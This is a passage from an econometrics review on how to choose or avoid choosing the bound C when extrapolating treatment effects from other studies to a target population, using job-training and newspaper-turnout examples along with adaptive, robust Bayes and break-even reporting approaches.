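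The Lipschitz class also requires two studies with identical recorded characteristics to have identical effects. Ishihara and Kitagawa show how to relax this requirement by adding a constant to the allowed gap between different studies, but the analyst must then choose that constant too. They say in their conclusion that they know of no theoretically justifiable way to choose C from the data.

### Does the choice matter for job training?

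The choice between the two methods of setting C makes little difference for the three target countries. The table also gives the bound above which the minimax-regret rule would randomise, calculated from the bias-to-noise ratios that Ishihara and Kitagawa report.

| | Japan | United Kingdom | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from cross-validation | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C from marginal likelihood | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
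| C above which the rule randomises | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.078 |

If the programme must raise the employment rate by 0.05 to cover its cost, the weighted average that Ishihara and Kitagawa use favours adoption in Japan and the United Kingdom for every C they report of 0.02 or more. It favours rejection in Peru at every C.

When C is zero, the rule weights all 14 results by their precision, and the average effect is 0.020, below the cost. As C rises, the rule puts more weight on the closest trial. This is the United States trial for Japan and the United Kingdom (estimate 0.071) and the Argentine result for women for Peru (estimate 0.005).

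Much larger bounds would make the recommendation less certain if the policy maker is willing to randomise. At C = 0.10, the minimax-regret rule that adds normal noise would adopt the programme with probability 0.67 in Japan and 0.59 in the United Kingdom.

For Japan, the choice between rules matters more than the choice between the two methods, since the plug-in rule rejects the programme at a C of 0.025. A large enough C would reverse that decision, because the minimax-MSE estimator also shifts its weight towards the closest trial as C grows, but more slowly.

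### Adapting to an unknown bound

Adaptation avoids choosing a bound. The analyst instead picks the procedure with the smallest adaptation regret, which is the procedure's maximum ratio to the benchmark. *Adapting to Misspecification* develops this approach for estimators under squared error.

The paper's main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout in American counties. An unbiased estimator gives 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A more precise estimator that may be biased gives 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09. The difference of 0.17 is a noisy estimate of the second estimator's bias, with a standard error of about 0.107.

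Soft thresholding, a simple adaptive method, shrinks the estimated bias towards zero before correcting for it. Here it shrinks the estimated bias by 0.64 standard errors, from 0.17 to 0.10, so the final estimate is 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36. If the estimated bias had been smaller than 0.64 standard errors, the method would have treated it as zero.

The method's mean squared error is at most 46 per cent above what someone who knew the size of the bias could achieve. No method can guarantee an excess below 44 per cent. Always using the unbiased estimator can produce an excess of 145 per cent.

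*Adapting to Misspecification* argues that adaptation can also help researchers who disagree about the bound. If the largest ratio is small, each side gives up little by accepting the adaptive estimate. The ratio is large when the biased estimator is far more precise than the unbiased one, and in that case the paper suggests capping the worst-case error, for instance at 50 per cent above that of the unbiased estimator.

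*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to researchers who are unsure how much weight to give the risk that their model is wrong. Its adaptive rules also use squared error. For policy choice, Ishihara and Kitagawa say only that adaptation "might be applicable" to their problem.

The two-study example suggests that it is, though the tuning has to change. Here study 1 is the unbiased estimator, and the biased but precise one is the weighted average that gives study 2 a weight of 0.8. Acting on the sign of the soft-thresholding estimate amounts to the following rule:

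- adopt the new policy if study 1's estimate is above 0.75;
- reject it if study 1's estimate is below −0.75;
- otherwise, follow the sign of the weighted average.

The cut-off of 0.75 comes from the formula that *Adapting to Misspecification* gives for squared error. The table compares the worst-case regret, calculated numerically, of the rule with this cut-off and a rule with a cut-off of 0.4.

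| True C | Benchmark rule | Study 1 alone | Adaptive, cut-off 0.75 | Adaptive, cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.093 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.390 | 0.275 |
| No limit | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.401 | 0.278 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, worst-case regret is at most 1.63 times the benchmark's, whatever the true bound is. The largest ratio is 2.24 when the decision uses study 1 alone and 2.36 with a cut-off of 0.75. A cut-off tuned for squared error brings study 2 into the decision too often, because squared error penalises bias less than regret does.

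All of this depends on having a study from the target population. Japan has no such trial, and without one, every estimator's mean squared error can be arbitrarily large if C has no limit. But if there is a single study from elsewhere, acting on the sign of its estimate always keeps worst-case regret below twice the minimum, so a policy maker who can accept that loss doesn't need to choose C.

### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt

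A policy maker might also want a confidence interval for the welfare difference that is short when the populations are alike and long when they are not. *Adapting to Misspecification* cites a proof by Timothy Armstrong and Michal Kolesár that this is impossible in its setting. Any interval that is valid for every size of bias must be nearly as long, on average, as the interval based on the unbiased estimator alone, even when the bias is close to zero. Mark Low proved a related result in 1997 for intervals around the value of an unknown smooth function.

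In the two-study example, the 95 per cent interval from study 1 extends 1.96 on either side of its estimate. Someone who knew that the effect was the same in both populations could use the weighted average of the two estimates, whose interval extends only 0.88 on either side. But a gap of 0.5 between the two effects would be hard to detect, because the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 1.12. A valid interval therefore has to be wide enough to allow for such a gap even when there isn't one.

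Decision rules can adapt because they only have to come within some percentage of the benchmark under each bound, but a 95 per cent interval has to contain the truth at least 95 per cent of the time in every state. In the newspaper example, an interval of the usual length centred on the soft-thresholding estimate contains the truth between 93 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the bias. Anyone who wants a much shorter interval that still has 95 per cent coverage in every state has to assume a bound.

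### Priors on only what the data can teach

With a robust Bayes rule, the policy maker puts a prior on quantities that the data can reveal, such as the effect in the study population. For the others, such as the gap between that population and the target population, the policy maker uses the worst case instead of a prior.

Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) derive such rules for the problems considered here in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*. The rules still need a bound, because without one the worst case over the gap would be unbounded. With one study, the paper assumes that the target effect is within a known distance k of the study effect. With several studies, it assumes a known C.

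The prior is deliberately simple, with the study effect equally likely to be m or −m, and the policy maker chooses m. The policy maker can then consider the worst possible gap either before or after seeing the data. This timing can change the decision, although it would not for a Bayesian with a single prior.

If the policy maker considers the worst gap after seeing the data and k is larger than m, the best rule is to adopt the new policy with probability (k + m)/(2k) when the estimate is positive and (k − m)/(2k) when it is negative. If the policy maker considers the worst gap before seeing the data, acting on the sign of the estimate is optimal as long as (k + m)/(2k) is at least Φ(m/σ), where σ is the study's standard error. When (k + m)/(2k) is less than Φ(m/σ), many rules are optimal, including one that adds normal noise to the estimate.

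The table gives the probability of adoption when m and σ are both 0.5 and the study's estimate is 0.3. Where several rules are optimal, it uses the one with normal noise.

| k | Robust Bayes, worst gap considered before the data | Robust Bayes, worst gap considered after the data | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

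The probabilities in all three columns fall as k rises, so the prior does not make the choice of k less important. The after-data rule also does not depend on the size of the estimate. With k = 1, it adopts with probability 0.75 whether the estimate is 0.01 or 3. If the study effect were 3, the target effect could be as high as 4, and the rule would then have a regret of 1. This happens because the prior allows only two possible study effects, neither near 3.

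If the policy maker cannot randomise, the after-data rule is to act on the sign of the estimate, whatever k is. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that, with several studies, each study's weight is its effect at the chosen prior point divided by its squared standard error. C then affects only which of the two prior points favours adoption. But the policy maker must choose a prior effect for every study, which may be no easier than choosing C.

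### Reporting where the decision changes

Analysts can also report the largest C at which a decision holds and let readers judge whether the true bound could be larger. Yata's decision not to build more schools, for example, holds for bounds up to 0.55, nearly four times the estimated lower limit.

Analysts sometimes need to report the smallest C that supports a decision as well as the largest. For Japan, the decision to adopt the job-training programme holds only for C between about 0.02 and 0.070. A reader who thinks that training has nearly the same effect everywhere would choose a C below 0.02, and so should reject the programme.

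They should also say what "holds" means. The United States trial's estimate exceeds the cost by 0.021, and Japan is 0.82 units away from that trial. Ignoring sampling noise, the programme is certain to be worth its cost in Japan only if C is below 0.026. Between 0.026 and 0.070, adopting it still minimises worst-case regret, but it could be a mistake even if the trial's estimate were exact.

Readers also need a way to judge whether a bound is plausible. A C of 0.070 allows the effect on employment to differ by up to 7 percentage points between men and women in otherwise identical populations. The estimated gap was above 7 points in Argentina and Colombia and below 7 points in the other three comparisons. Noise inflates gaps like these, but they still give little reason to be confident that the true bound is below 0.070.

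This approach needs no prior and no trial in the target population, and it works with both plug-in and minimax-regret rules. It also shows when the choice of C doesn't matter, as with the bounds that cross-validation and marginal likelihood gave for job training. But some plausible bounds may favour adoption while others favour rejection. The policy maker then has to choose a bound, or use an adaptive rule if there is a study from the target population.

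An analyst who already knows where the decision changes could pick a range that avoids that point, so it is safer to fix the range before computing any decisions. It is also safer to extend the range well above the lower limit from the data, because an understated bound can do unlimited harm.
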